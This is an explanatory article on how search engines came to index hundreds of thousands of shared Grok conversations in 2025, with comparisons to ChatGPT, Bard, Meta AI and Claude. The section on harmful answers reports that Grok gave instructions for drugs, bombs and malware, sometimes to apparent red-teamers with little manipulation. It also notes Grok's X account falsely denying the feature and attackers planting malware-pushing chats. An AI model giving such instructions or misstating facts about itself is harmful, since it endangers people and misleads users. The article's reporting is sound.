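# The indexing of shared Grok conversations by search engines, August 2025

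## What Forbes reported and how a share link became a search result

On 20 August 2025 the American business magazine Forbes reported that search engines were listing hundreds of thousands of conversations with the AI chatbot Grok. In each case someone had pressed Grok's "share" button. eWeek's *Grok AI’s Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025) reports that Forbes found the conversations on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, with more than 370,000 on Google alone. Anyone could check the finding by searching Google for "site:grok.com/share", which brought up only shared Grok conversations because "site:" limits results to pages under a given address. The next day, a staff member at the marketing agency Momentic posted the query for others to try in *Google is indexing shared Grok conversations* (2025).

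Grok is a chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, launched in November 2023. It competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A user types a request, called a prompt, and Grok replies. The user can continue the conversation for as long as they like.

Users had shared these exchanges themselves, and nobody broke into xAI's computers to get them. The dispute is over what those users thought sharing meant. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that the share function carried no disclaimer that a chat might become public. The German technology news site heise online, in *Private chats with Grok can be found publicly via Google*, likewise faulted Grok for not telling users directly that search engines could reach the links.

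Two users spoke to Forbes about the indexing. Andrew Clifford, a British journalist, had used Grok to draft tweets and did not know that strangers could find those chats through a search engine. He said he would be "a bit peeved", though the chats contained nothing he needed to hide, and he had by then switched to Gemini. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had shared conversations with his team and was surprised to learn that Google was indexing them "despite no warnings of it", as eWeek quotes him. Two people cannot show how common the misunderstanding was, but if someone who studies AI models professionally misunderstood the share button, carelessness is a poor explanation for why other users did.

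### From the button to the search page

Suppose a woman asks Grok to compare two treatments for back pain and wants her brother to read the answer. When she presses "share", Grok creates a unique web address under grok.com/share that opens a copy of the conversation. She sends this address, called the share link, to her brother, who can open it and read the conversation without logging in.

The server sends the page to anyone who requests its address and can't distinguish the brother from anyone else, even though the exchange feels private to the two of them. Those requesting it can include crawlers, the programs search engines use to follow links and fetch pages.

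Google's guide for website owners describes its search process as crawling, indexing and serving. Because there is no central register of web pages, Google first has to learn that an address exists, a step it calls URL discovery. Its crawler, Googlebot, may then visit the page. Googlebot skips pages that the site's owner has told it not to fetch, and it may be unable to open pages that require a login. The page with the back-pain conversation does not require a login. Googlebot also runs the page's JavaScript in a recent version of Chrome, so it receives text that loads only after the page opens, much as the brother does.

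The next step is indexing. Google analyses the page's text, groups the page with any near-duplicates, and picks one page to represent the group. It may store that page in its index, the database from which it draws search results, but does not guarantee this for any page.

Finally, a stranger can find the conversation without having a Grok account or being sent the link. If Google ranks it high enough, it may appear among the medical websites when he searches for a question about back pain. He may also run the site search, which does not require a subject in mind.

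### What robots.txt and noindex do

A website's owner can leave a page open to anyone who has the link and still keep it out of search results. Owners have two tools for managing search engines, and people often confuse them. One is robots.txt, a file in which the owner asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages. The other is noindex, an instruction to search engines not to list a particular page, given either as a tag in the page's code or as a header in the server's response.

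So a site uses robots.txt to control which pages crawlers fetch, and noindex to keep pages out of search results. Google says in *Block Search indexing with noindex* that it will drop a page entirely from its results once Googlebot has fetched it and found the noindex instruction, even if other websites link to it. The two settings combine in four ways.

| Crawling under robots.txt | noindex on the page | What Google does |
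|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Absent | Fetches the page and may list it with its text |
| Allowed | Present | Fetches the page, finds the instruction and leaves the page out of results |
| Blocked | Absent | Does not fetch the page, but may list its address if it finds a link to it elsewhere |
| Blocked | Present | Does not fetch the page, so never finds the instruction, and may still list the address |

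The combination in the last row, robots.txt plus noindex, gives less protection than noindex alone, though it looks like more. A crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page, so it never sees the noindex. Google can still find the address through a link on another website, and robots.txt does not forbid listing it. Google's documentation, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, warns that such a page "can still appear in search results". Search Engine Journal also reports that Martin Splitt of Google advises site owners against using both on the same page, since Google might index it anyway with limited information. In Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, Matt Southern found this combination on the share pages of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in July 2026.

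Digital Journal reported that Grok's pages had no access control or noindex directive, and that crawlers followed and indexed them. The pages therefore seem to belong in the first row.

The search results support part of this. Pages in the second row do not stay in Google's results, so the Grok conversations that Google was listing cannot have carried a noindex that Googlebot had read. A noindex that xAI had added only recently would not explain all the listings. Old entries could have remained, because Google may take months to revisit a page, but the staff member at Momentic was seeing results only a day old on 21 August.

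Ruling out the two blocked rows takes more guesswork. In PC Gamer's *Despite Grok's claims to the contrary, over 370,000 xAI conversations*, Andy Edser describes running a search and finding a conversation about how criminals produce illegal drugs. A chat is easier to find by its subject if Google has the text, and Google would not have the text of a page it had never fetched. Edser's result therefore fits with Google being allowed to crawl the pages better than with it being blocked, though it does not prove it. The obvious evidence would be grok.com's robots.txt from that August, but neither Edser nor the reporters at Fortune and the BBC printed it.

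It is even less clear what xAI did with these settings later. In *ChatGPT Chats Are Being Indexed by Google*, a marketing-software company's blog post with later updates, Kravcenko (2025) reports that as of May 2026 some Grok share pages had noindex and some did not. The post deserves little weight because it shows no test results and dates OpenAI's August 2025 removal of ChatGPT conversations to 2026.

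### How crawlers found links that users had sent privately

Googlebot could read a shared conversation because nothing blocked it, but that does not explain how it found the address. Lambert shared his links with colleagues, and a crawler does not have access to a team's messages.

According to Google's guide, Google learns of new addresses mainly through links on pages it already knows and through sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners submit for crawling. Gary Illyes of Google says that most new addresses come from links on pages Google has crawled before, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Releases New ‘How Search Works’ Episode On Crawling*.

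The innocent explanation is that users posted the links in public, such as on a social network or forum, and search engines found them there and indexed the conversations a few days later. Anthropic gave this explanation for shared Claude chats in 2026. It told Axios (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026) that it gives search engines no sitemap or directory of chats, and that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can find it. Some Grok users had a motive to post their links. Forbes also reported that marketers were discussing how to create and share Grok conversations so that Google would index them.

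Musk's social network X may have helped Google find such links. MediaPost's *Search Found Indexing Grok Chats Too, Same Mistakes As ChatGPT* notes that in 2015 the network, then called Twitter, renewed an agreement to give Google a near real-time feed of tweets. Through such a feed, a share link in a public post could reach Google quickly. The article gives no evidence that this happened with Grok, or that the agreement was still in effect in 2025.

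The less innocent explanation is that xAI supplied the addresses itself. Nolan wrote that Grok's share links "were automatically published on Grok's website", and PC Gamer and MediaPost used much the same words. If the phrase means that grok.com listed shared conversations or submitted them in a sitemap, Google would have received Lambert's links along with everyone else's, however discreetly he sent them. But the phrase can also mean only that each shared page has an address on grok.com, which is true of every share link and would not help a crawler find one. All three outlets were retelling the Forbes report, so their similar wording does not independently confirm the claim.

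The hundreds of thousands of indexed pages do not show whether Google found them through a sitemap or through links people had posted publicly, because xAI has not said how many share links Grok had created by then. If users had created 400,000, Google had indexed nearly all of them, which would be hard to explain without a sitemap. If they had created 40 million, Google had indexed about one in a hundred, and careless posting would be enough to explain that. Lambert's case does not settle the question either, because his remark does not specify which channel he used, and Google could have found the link if a single colleague had pasted it on a public page.

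A third theory, which circulates among people who work in search marketing, is that Google may pick up unlinked addresses from its other products. Kravcenko, writing about ChatGPT, suggests Chrome's security checks and Gmail's link previews as possible sources, but concedes that most of this is speculation. Google's guide mentions no such route. The theory also fits the Grok case badly, because Bing was listing the conversations too, and Bing belongs to Microsoft and has no access to Gmail or Chrome data. Copies also turned up outside search engines. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations, some of them Grok's, on the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages.

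A copy of grok.com's sitemap from the summer of 2025 or a plain statement from xAI would probably settle the matter. The company did not comment to Forbes and did not immediately answer Fortune.

Google places responsibility for indexing on publishers. When ChatGPT conversations appeared in its results a few weeks before Grok's, a spokesperson said that no search engine controls which pages become public, and that "publishers of these pages have full control over whether they are indexed", according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*. Another Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, took the same position on Claude in 2026.

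Google's account of how indexing works is close to right. A login would have kept Googlebot out, and a noindex rule that Googlebot could read would have kept the pages out of Google's search results. "Full control" is a slight overstatement, because a noindex works only after the next crawl and Google itself cautions that other search engines may interpret the rule differently. The larger problem is that the "publisher" of a page on grok.com is xAI, not the user. Users such as the woman with the back pain cannot add a header to xAI's server or edit its robots.txt, so they never had the control Google describes.

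### How many conversations Google had indexed

Forbes reported more than 370,000 indexed conversations. The BBC found nearly 300,000 in its own Google search on Thursday 21 August, a day after the Forbes report, according to its article *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*.

Both figures are Google's estimates of how many pages match a query, so the gap between them does not show that 70,000 conversations vanished overnight. Google does not offer site searches as a way of counting pages. Its help page on the operator, *site*, warns site owners who want to know how many of their pages are indexed that a site search does not necessarily return all of them. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s “Site:” Operator Won’t Show You Everything That’s Indexed* quotes Illyes as saying in a podcast that the operator "shows me some of the pages that are indexed".

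The estimate works pretty well for a small website but can be far off for a large and changing one, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Site Command Not A Great Estimate* (2014). That article cites a 2012 video in which Matt Cutts of Google said the same, and quotes the search specialist Enrico Altavilla, who advised against relying on Google's reported totals for "serious activities". The article is old, but nothing on Google's current help page suggests that the problem has gone away. With several hundred thousand share pages and new ones arriving daily, one would expect two searches on consecutive days to return different totals.

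Some accounts also dropped the estimate's qualifications. The BBC and eWeek tied the 370,000 to Google, but Fortune attributed it to "search engines", and nobody published a separate figure for Bing or DuckDuckGo. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Leaks Hundreds of Thousands of User Conversations via Search Engines* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that presents the estimate as a count, stating that xAI's chatbot "exposed over 370,000 user conversations".

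The evidence allows little more precision than "hundreds of thousands" of indexed pages. The number of people whose chats became searchable against their expectations is smaller by an unknown amount, because one person may have shared many conversations and marketers created some of the pages on purpose. The number of conversations accessible by link is presumably larger than the number Google listed, because Google does not index everything it finds.

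### From the first warnings to the Forbes report

The indexing began before August. PC Gamer notes that users had been warning since at least January 2025, about seven months before Forbes published its report, that Google was listing Grok chats. The warnings drew little attention.

At the end of July, news outlets reported that shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google's results, and OpenAI withdrew the option that had put them there. Around August 1, Grok's account on X posted that Grok had no such feature. Musk replied "Grok ftw", short for "for the win". The post was false, but a chatbot's posts about its own product are generated text and can be wrong, so it is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers knew. Musk's reply is harder to dismiss because he headed the company and was presenting Grok as the safer choice. Edser guesses that Musk was unaware of the feature.

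The share function kept working as before. Edser found indexed conversations dated 10 August, nine days after the denial. Forbes published on 20 August, and search engines were still adding newly shared Grok conversations to their results when MediaPost covered the story.

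## What the indexed conversations contained

In August 2025, reporters learned what the Grok pages contained by running searches and opening some of the results, but none said how many they had read. Their examples fall into four groups: ordinary tasks, personal material, harmful answers, and conversations that marketers had created to influence search results. The fullest account is *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025), the Forbes report that broke the story.

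Some of the conversations were mundane. Clifford, the British journalist, had asked Grok to summarise newspaper front pages and write tweets for his website, and Lambert had asked it to summarise his own blog posts. The BBC saw requests for weight-loss meal plans and for a secure password, which would be compromised if the user adopted it and a search engine listed the page.

### Personal material

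Martin also read intimate questions about medicine and psychology, and found a user's name, personal details and at least one password. The BBC saw detailed questions about medical conditions. On the share pages, Forbes could also open images, spreadsheets and some text documents that users had uploaded. A user who asks Grok to total one column of a spreadsheet may forget that sharing the conversation also shares the other columns, which could expose customers or patients who never used Grok.

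Some shared chatbot conversations contained access keys for cloud services as well as passwords. AI Incident Database's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) reprints the account of a researcher who collected 143,142 archived share links from six chatbots, including Grok, and found such keys. The researcher did not say which chatbot's pages contained them.

The BBC notes that a shared transcript may hide the user's account details, but everything the user typed remains. Suppose the woman with back pain had told Grok that she is the only vet in a small harbour town, that she had a second operation in March, and that her business partner does not know how strong her painkillers are. Even without her name on the page, anyone in the town would recognise her from the first detail and then learn the other two. Indexing makes this more likely because Google might show the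 conversation to a client searching for the town's vet.

Software that removes names and phone numbers would not protect a user who revealed sensitive information without typing either. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of personal information on conversations with OpenAI's models. The detector missed many sensitive passages, including questions revealing drug use and stories revealing sexual preferences.

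An AI model can also infer things that users never state. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves, for example by age or religion, and had a model guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. However, country and gender are far from enough to identify someone by name, and the model misclassified half of the women as men. It also used whole histories, whereas a share page holds one conversation.

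### Harmful answers and xAI's rules

The harmful answers made the headlines. Martin found instructions for making fentanyl and methamphetamine, building a bomb and writing malware, as well as suicide methods and a detailed plan to assassinate Musk. Nolan also read an assassination plan, and a chat about making a Class A drug, the most serious category in British law. The BBC saw drug instructions too, and PC Gamer's Andy Edser found the conversation about drug production mentioned earlier. Reporters at four outlets saw answers about drugs, though some may have read the same page. Forbes is the only source for the bomb instructions, the malware instructions and the suicide methods.

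Two xAI documents restricted what users could do with Grok that August. The *Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 9 June, prohibited hacking and "critically harming or promoting critically harming human life". That wording includes the user's own life, so it covers suicide. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective from 2 January, prohibited developing biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction, as well as illegal activity in general, which would include making drugs.

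These rules bind the user. The terms treat even Grok's answers as the user's content and make the user responsible for them. Someone who asked for bomb instructions may have broken the contract, but the contract could not stop Grok from answering. For that, xAI had to rely on Grok's training to refuse such requests and any filters it had placed around the model.

Some of the people who asked about drugs and bombs probably had no intention of making them. Martin thinks security engineers, trust-and-safety staff and red-teamers, who test a model by deliberately trying to make it break its rules, probably wrote some of these prompts. xAI's policy let people circumvent safeguards only if they belonged to an "official Red Team" or otherwise had the company's permission, and nobody has reported whether any of these users met either condition.

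A tester's motives matter much less for judging Grok than for judging the tester, because Grok gave the answer either way and had no reliable way to identify the user. The pages came from xAI's own website, so they are better evidence than screenshots, which anyone can fake. They therefore show that the safeguards failed in these cases.

The indexed conversations are poor evidence of how often the safeguards failed, because a tester who gets nineteen refusals and one answer will probably share the answer. Edser wrote in PC Gamer that "little manipulation was necessary" in the conversations he had read, which would suggest weak safeguards, but he did not say how many that was. None of the four outlets reported whether the instructions would have worked.

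Publishing the answers was a separate failure. Once a search engine had indexed these pages, someone Grok had refused to answer could read the answer it had given someone else. If xAI checked conversations for dangerous content before publishing them, it missed these.

### Conversations written for Google

Clifford and Lambert had not expected the exposure, but marketers wanted it. Martin found them trading ideas on LinkedIn and BlackHatWorld, a forum for search marketers, about making their businesses more prominent in Google's results. Nolan explains that a business could script a chat that mentions its product alongside popular search terms and then share it. The shared page could also link to the business's website. Search engines treat such links, called backlinks, as a sign that a site is worth showing.

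Satish Kumar, who runs the search-marketing agency Pyrite Technologies, showed Forbes how a company had used Grok to manipulate the results for people looking for someone to write their PhD dissertation. He said people were "actively using tactics to push these pages into Google's index". If he is right, some of the pages in Google's estimate were there because their creators had worked to get them indexed, and Google would not have needed a sitemap from xAI to find them.

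It is unclear how well the tactic worked. Nolan points out that Google could treat such pages as spam, which would hurt the business's ranking. xAI's terms also prohibited spamming but did not define it.

In December 2025 the security company Huntress reported that attackers had created Grok and ChatGPT conversations that looked like technical help and led Mac users to install data-stealing software. The chats appeared near the top of Google's results for searches such as how to free up disk space, according to IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025).

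Accounts differ on how the pages appeared in Google's search results. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes them as unpaid results, while the headline of Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) attributes them to advertisements. If Huntress is right, Google was still listing some Grok share pages almost four months after the Forbes report.

### How common toxic conversations were

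These articles can't be used to estimate how common each kind of conversation was, because reporters choose newsworthy examples and searching for a topic such as bombs turns up conversations about it. The best available measurement comes from *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 142,808 conversations that people shared from five chatbots. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for addresses matching each chatbot's share links, opened the pages with an automated browser and saved the text. They obtained 14,415 Grok conversations, dated from December 2024 to October 2025.

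Most of these Grok users' requests were unremarkable. A language model classified 42.8% of their messages as seeking information and 11.4% as writing.

Yan and colleagues then ran the conversations through OpenAI's moderation tool, a commercial filter for harmful content, and Detoxify, a freely available model that scores text for rudeness, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on people's identity. They counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

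OpenAI's tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's turns, compared with 2.9% of ChatGPT's. It flagged 4.0% of Grok users' turns, compared with 2.8% of ChatGPT users' turns. Detoxify ranked the chatbots differently, with Claude conversations averaging the highest score per message (0.041), followed by Grok (0.026) and ChatGPT (0.015).

The Claude result is based on only 946 conversations, and a few long ones seem to have produced it. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies, but those replies came from only about 45 conversations (4.8%). Both tools flagged replies in a larger share of Grok's conversations than of any other assistant's. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each tool flagged at least one message.

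| Chatbot | Conversations | User's messages, OpenAI tool | User's messages, Detoxify | Chatbot's replies, OpenAI tool | Chatbot's replies, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 7.5% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 7.1% | 11.0% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 7.9% | 10.1% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude | 946 | 6.1% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

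In the table, OpenAI's tool flagged users' messages in a slightly smaller share of Grok conversations than ChatGPT conversations, but flagged the chatbot's replies in a larger share. This gives little support to the idea that Grok simply attracted ruder users. It fits with Grok producing such text more readily, although the gap is only about two conversations in a hundred.

The gap has other possible explanations. People chose what to share, and Yan and colleagues expect that they held back conversations they thought inappropriate. Grok's users may also have been more inclined to share outrageous replies, which would raise Grok's rate even if the models behaved alike. The collection periods differ too, since the ChatGPT conversations go back to May 2023 and span four model upgrades, while the Grok conversations cover less than a year. Self-selection is less of a problem for the narrower question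 of what strangers could find on Grok's pages, because Google also listed only conversations that users had shared.

Toxicity scores also do not measure how dangerous a conversation is. A polite explanation of how to build a bomb could score close to zero on Detoxify, while a crude joke would score high. So we cannot use the ShareChat figures to estimate how many pages resembled the ones Forbes described.

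### How common personal data was

ShareChat cannot be used to count personal data, because the researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar details. They also dropped conversations in languages that their privacy software did not cover. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a release downloaded in August 2026, which contains 13,149 Grok conversations.

In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) counted personal data in conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, but not from Grok. They collected the conversations in August 2025 and had a language model read the users' side of 100,342 of them. The model found personal data in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Locations made up 39% of the disclosures, profile details such as names 25%, health information 3.6%, and credentials such as passwords and access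 keys 2.8%. The study rated about three quarters of the disclosures as low-risk.

The true share of conversations containing personal data is probably higher than the model found. Three privacy experts checked a sample of 200 conversations and found personal data in 31 of the 117 that the model had not flagged. The sample deliberately mixed conversations with and without disclosures, so its rate can't be applied directly to the full set. But if the model missed a similar proportion of the 92,000 conversations it did not flag, it missed more conversations with personal data than it identified.

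Estimates of how much personal information the conversations contain depend at least as much on how it is defined as on the tool used to detect it. Mollaeefar and colleagues ignored public figures and well-known places. Mireshghallah and colleagues counted any name of a person or organisation, among other things, and found personal information in over 70% of the queries they examined.

Nobody has published a comparable count of Grok conversations containing personal data, and the rates for other chatbots vary too widely to give a useful estimate. In Mollaeefar and colleagues' data, the model flagged 7% of ChatGPT conversations, 10% of Gemini's and 37% of Copilot's. Those rates would mean about 26,000 to 136,000 Grok conversations containing personal data, based on Google's estimate of 370,000 Grok pages.

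## How ChatGPT and other chatbots exposed shared conversations

Three weeks before Forbes reported on Grok, Fast Company found ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. As with Grok, users had clicked a share button. But OpenAI, unlike xAI, had asked them whether search engines could list what they shared, and many seem to have agreed without realising it.

### The share button and the tick box

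A ChatGPT user chose a conversation and pressed "share", which created a link that anyone could open. Allowing the conversation to appear in web searches was a second, optional step. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, reproduced the window for this step, which was titled "Public link created". Below the title was an empty box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the explanation "Allows it to be shown in web searches", followed by the link and a button to copy it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*, the explanation was in smaller, greyer type than the label.

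The link worked whether or not the user ticked the box. If the woman with back pain had used ChatGPT, she could have sent her brother the link without ticking the box, and OpenAI would not have offered the page to search engines.

OpenAI seems to have introduced the box in late April 2025. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* (2025) compares two archived versions of OpenAI's help page. On 26 April, OpenAI still told users that shared links "are not indexed by search engines", but by 28 April it told them they could turn indexing on. If OpenAI updated the page promptly, the option lasted about three months. Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* reports that OpenAI released the option quietly and does not appear to have promoted it much, so many users probably first saw the box when they tried to send someone a link.

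### From 4,500 conversations to nearly 100,000

On 30 July 2025, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* published the first count, of nearly 4,500 conversations. Its reporter found them with a Google site search for part of the share link's address. Many contained no personal details. In others, people discussed addiction, abuse or their mental health, and one user described their sex life, their family history and their unhappiness in a foreign country. ChatGPT did not show users' names, but some people had written enough about themselves to be identifiable.

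Less than a week later, the number had grown about twentyfold. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a researcher's collection of conversations that users had set to share publicly and Google had indexed. The collection included the alleged texts of non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts, and many requests for LinkedIn posts. OpenAI did not dispute the figure when 404 Media asked about it.

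A likely reason Fast Company's count was lower than 404 Media's is that a site search can leave out indexed pages. A researcher can find more of them by running many narrower searches and combining the results. Fast Company had warned that its count was probably incomplete because Google might not index every conversation, but that cannot explain the gap, since 404 Media's figure also covers only conversations Google had indexed.

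A third figure also suggests that 4,500 was far too low. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that nearly 50,000 shared ChatGPT conversations disappeared from Google's index in one day.

The same article describes 110,000 ChatGPT conversations on the Internet Archive, but this is a count of something else. The archived ChatGPT conversations in the ShareChat dataset go back to May 2023, almost two years before OpenAI's help page mentioned that users could turn indexing on. The archive was therefore saving shared conversations before the checkbox for indexing existed, and leaving it unticked would not necessarily have kept a conversation out of the archive.

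### OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI at first defended the notice as "sufficiently clear". On 31 July, the day after Fast Company's report, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced on X that the company was removing the option. He called it a "short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations" and said it had created too many opportunities for people to share things by accident. The change was to reach all users by the next morning.

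In his explanation, Stuckey conceded the main criticism. He still stressed that users had opted in by choosing a conversation and then ticking the box, but he no longer treated that as a sufficient defence. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, objected to the experiment itself. According to Ars Technica, she told Fast Company that technology companies try things out on the public and "see if somebody complains".

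Removing the box stopped users from making more conversations searchable, but it did not clear those already listed. OpenAI added noindex to the shared pages and asked Google to remove them, according to an account reprinted by the AI Incident Database. Tens of thousands of results disappeared. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* cautioned that some could remain for a while because of caching.

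Site owners can use a Google tool to request quick removal of results, but it works only on Google, so Ars Technica expected that ChatGPT conversations might remain longer on other search engines. Without a similar request, Bing would have to revisit each page and read the new noindex rule before dropping it.

The Internet Archive also kept its copies of the share pages. Mark Graham, who directs its Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked for the pages to be excluded, and that the Archive would probably honour such a request.

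OpenAI still lets people share conversations by link. Its current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, states that the company does not intend search engines to index shared pages, but that "this does not make a link private". Deleting a conversation now also removes its share link, though according to Search Engine Journal it did not in August 2025.

### Why an opt-in box still misled people

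Some readers thought only the users were to blame. On Slashdot, a technology forum that reposted 404 Media's article, one commenter noted that the box was unticked by default, and another wrote that sharing publicly "IS A CHOICE". The objection is reasonable, because the words "web searches" were on the screen and users could get a working link without ticking anything.

Willison, who had seen similar comments elsewhere, thinks the confusion was understandable because "discoverable" is jargon and the explanation below it assumes users know several things. They have to understand that a web address can be impossible to guess but still open to anyone who has it, that "web searches" means Google and its competitors rather than a search function inside ChatGPT, and that a website can choose which of its pages those search engines list.

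Even users who know all this may not read the notice, because they want to send a link and many have learned to agree to any window that interrupts them. Willison adds that hardly anyone who shares a chat also wants it to appear in Google. A user might reasonably conclude that the label on the box was not meant literally.

The window's title may have made matters worse, because users read there that they had created a "public link" before they reached the box. Users who took "public" literally could have assumed that the page was already open to everyone and that ticking the box changed little. Others might have thought it meant that a friend could open the page, and ticked the box to make sure the friend could find it.

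The content of the indexed conversations is the best evidence that users misunderstood the notice, because few people would knowingly make their trauma and sex life searchable on Google alongside details that identify them. It doesn't show how often this happened, because some users surely wanted an audience, and the number who shared a conversation and left the box empty is unknown. The mistake need not have been common, though. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, so the nearly 100,000 indexed conversations amount to about one for every 7,000 users.

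### Bard and Meta AI

Google had made a simpler mistake in September 2023 with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. It let users share conversations by link, and about a week later those conversations appeared in Google's own search results. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) found that Bard's robots.txt did not block crawlers from the shared pages. Willison (2023) says the pages had no working noindex either, and quotes the wording that users saw: "Let anyone with the link see what you've selected".

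Danny Sullivan, a Google Search spokesman, said on 26 September that Google did not intend its search engine to index shared Bard chats and was working on blocking them. The Bard team then blocked crawling through robots.txt, which alone would not have guaranteed that the chats disappeared from search results. Google also removed them from the results directly, and they were gone by 28 September.

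Jack Krawczyk of the Bard team said that Google had indexed only the shared chats that people had linked to from blogs, forums and other public pages. That supports the innocent explanation that crawlers find share links by following them from public pages. Google also left out the noindex directive despite having written the documentation for it, which shows how easily a company can forget it.

Meta launched a standalone Meta AI app in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover, which exposed conversations without relying on search engines. By June, people were posting medical information and legal problems there. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reports that some users seemed to think the share button saved a chat privately.

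Willison considers Meta's design worse than OpenAI's, although he praises its wording. On 3 August, the app offered "Post to feed", described as sharing the conversation "so anyone can see it", and a separate link option for "specific people". The people who overshared in June may have seen vaguer text, because Willison took his screenshot almost two months after the first reports and noted that Meta might have changed the wording. Their oversharing therefore doesn't establish that even a plain notice fails.

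The Mozilla Foundation petitioned Meta to use the phone's standard sharing menu and notify people who had already posted (*Meta*, 2025). Meta later limited the feed to posts its staff had created or approved, according to CPO Magazine.

### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Search engines have twice indexed shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In September 2025, Forbes found Claude conversations on Google and Bing. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* puts the number in the hundreds, and AI CERTs, a weaker source, puts it at about 600. Anthropic told Forbes that it blocked Google's crawler and did not give search engines a list of shared chats, and that the conversations were visible only because users had posted the links online.

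Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and 'Bing'* notes that one of those users, whom Forbes had identified from a work-related chat, told Forbes they had not posted it. That does not refute Anthropic, because anyone who received the link could have posted it.

The conversations then disappeared from the results, but in late July 2026 Reddit users found that a site search for Claude's share pages again returned a long list. TechSpot (2026) reports at least 200 conversations, some containing CVs with contact details and others reportedly containing the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Users had been told that "anyone with the link" could view a shared conversation, but had not been clearly warned about search engines.

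Anthropic again attributed the indexing to links that people had posted publicly, and added that nobody could guess a share link. Public posting may well explain how Google found the addresses, but a noindex instruction that Google could read would have kept the pages out of its results anyway.

Reports differ on whether the pages had a noindex directive. The Decoder reported that they apparently lacked one. Southern, checking for Search Engine Journal on 27 July, found that the server was sending an equivalent header. But robots.txt also blocked crawlers from the share pages, so Google could not read the header. Daniel J. Glover, an independent consultant, had reported the same conflict a day earlier. Southern could not establish whether the header had been there before the weekend.

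Both accounts could be right if Anthropic added the header after the Reddit posts. The header may also have been there all along and people missed it, since it is in the server's response rather than the page's code. Either way, the crawler block probably came first, because Anthropic had told Forbes about blocking crawlers in 2025. Such a block does not stop search engines from listing a page, which would explain how the same thing happened twice.

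The chats had disappeared from Google by Monday 27 July. The header is unlikely to have removed them that quickly, because robots.txt was blocking crawlers from the pages, so Anthropic probably asked Google to remove them. They stayed visible for longer on two other search engines, Bing and Brave. That afternoon, Axios could still find Claude "artifacts", the documents and small apps that people make with the chatbot, on Google. Nolan (2026) points out in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that many of the shared chats remained open to anyone who had the link.

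Anthropic now gives users a much fuller warning. On its current help page, *Public links for shared chats*, it says that every shared chat page carries a noindex instruction, that some crawlers may ignore it, and that users should "treat a public link as public". Anthropic also leaves attached files out of the shared copy, whereas Forbes could open spreadsheets and images on Grok's share pages. But Anthropic does not mention robots.txt in its answer about search engines. If the robots.txt block that Southern found is still in place, Google cannot read the noindex instruction.

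### How Grok compares

| Service | What the user did | What the user was told | Conversations found | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2025 | Pressed "share" | Nothing about search engines | More than 370,000, by Google's estimate | Did not comment to Forbes; search engines were still adding new chats after the report |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Created a link, then ticked a box | Ticking the box "allows it to be shown in web searches" | Nearly 4,500 in a site search; nearly 100,000 in a researcher's collection | Announced the option's removal a day after the first report |
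| Bard, 2023 | Created a public link | Anyone with the link could see the chat | Unknown | Blocked crawling and removed the results in about two days |
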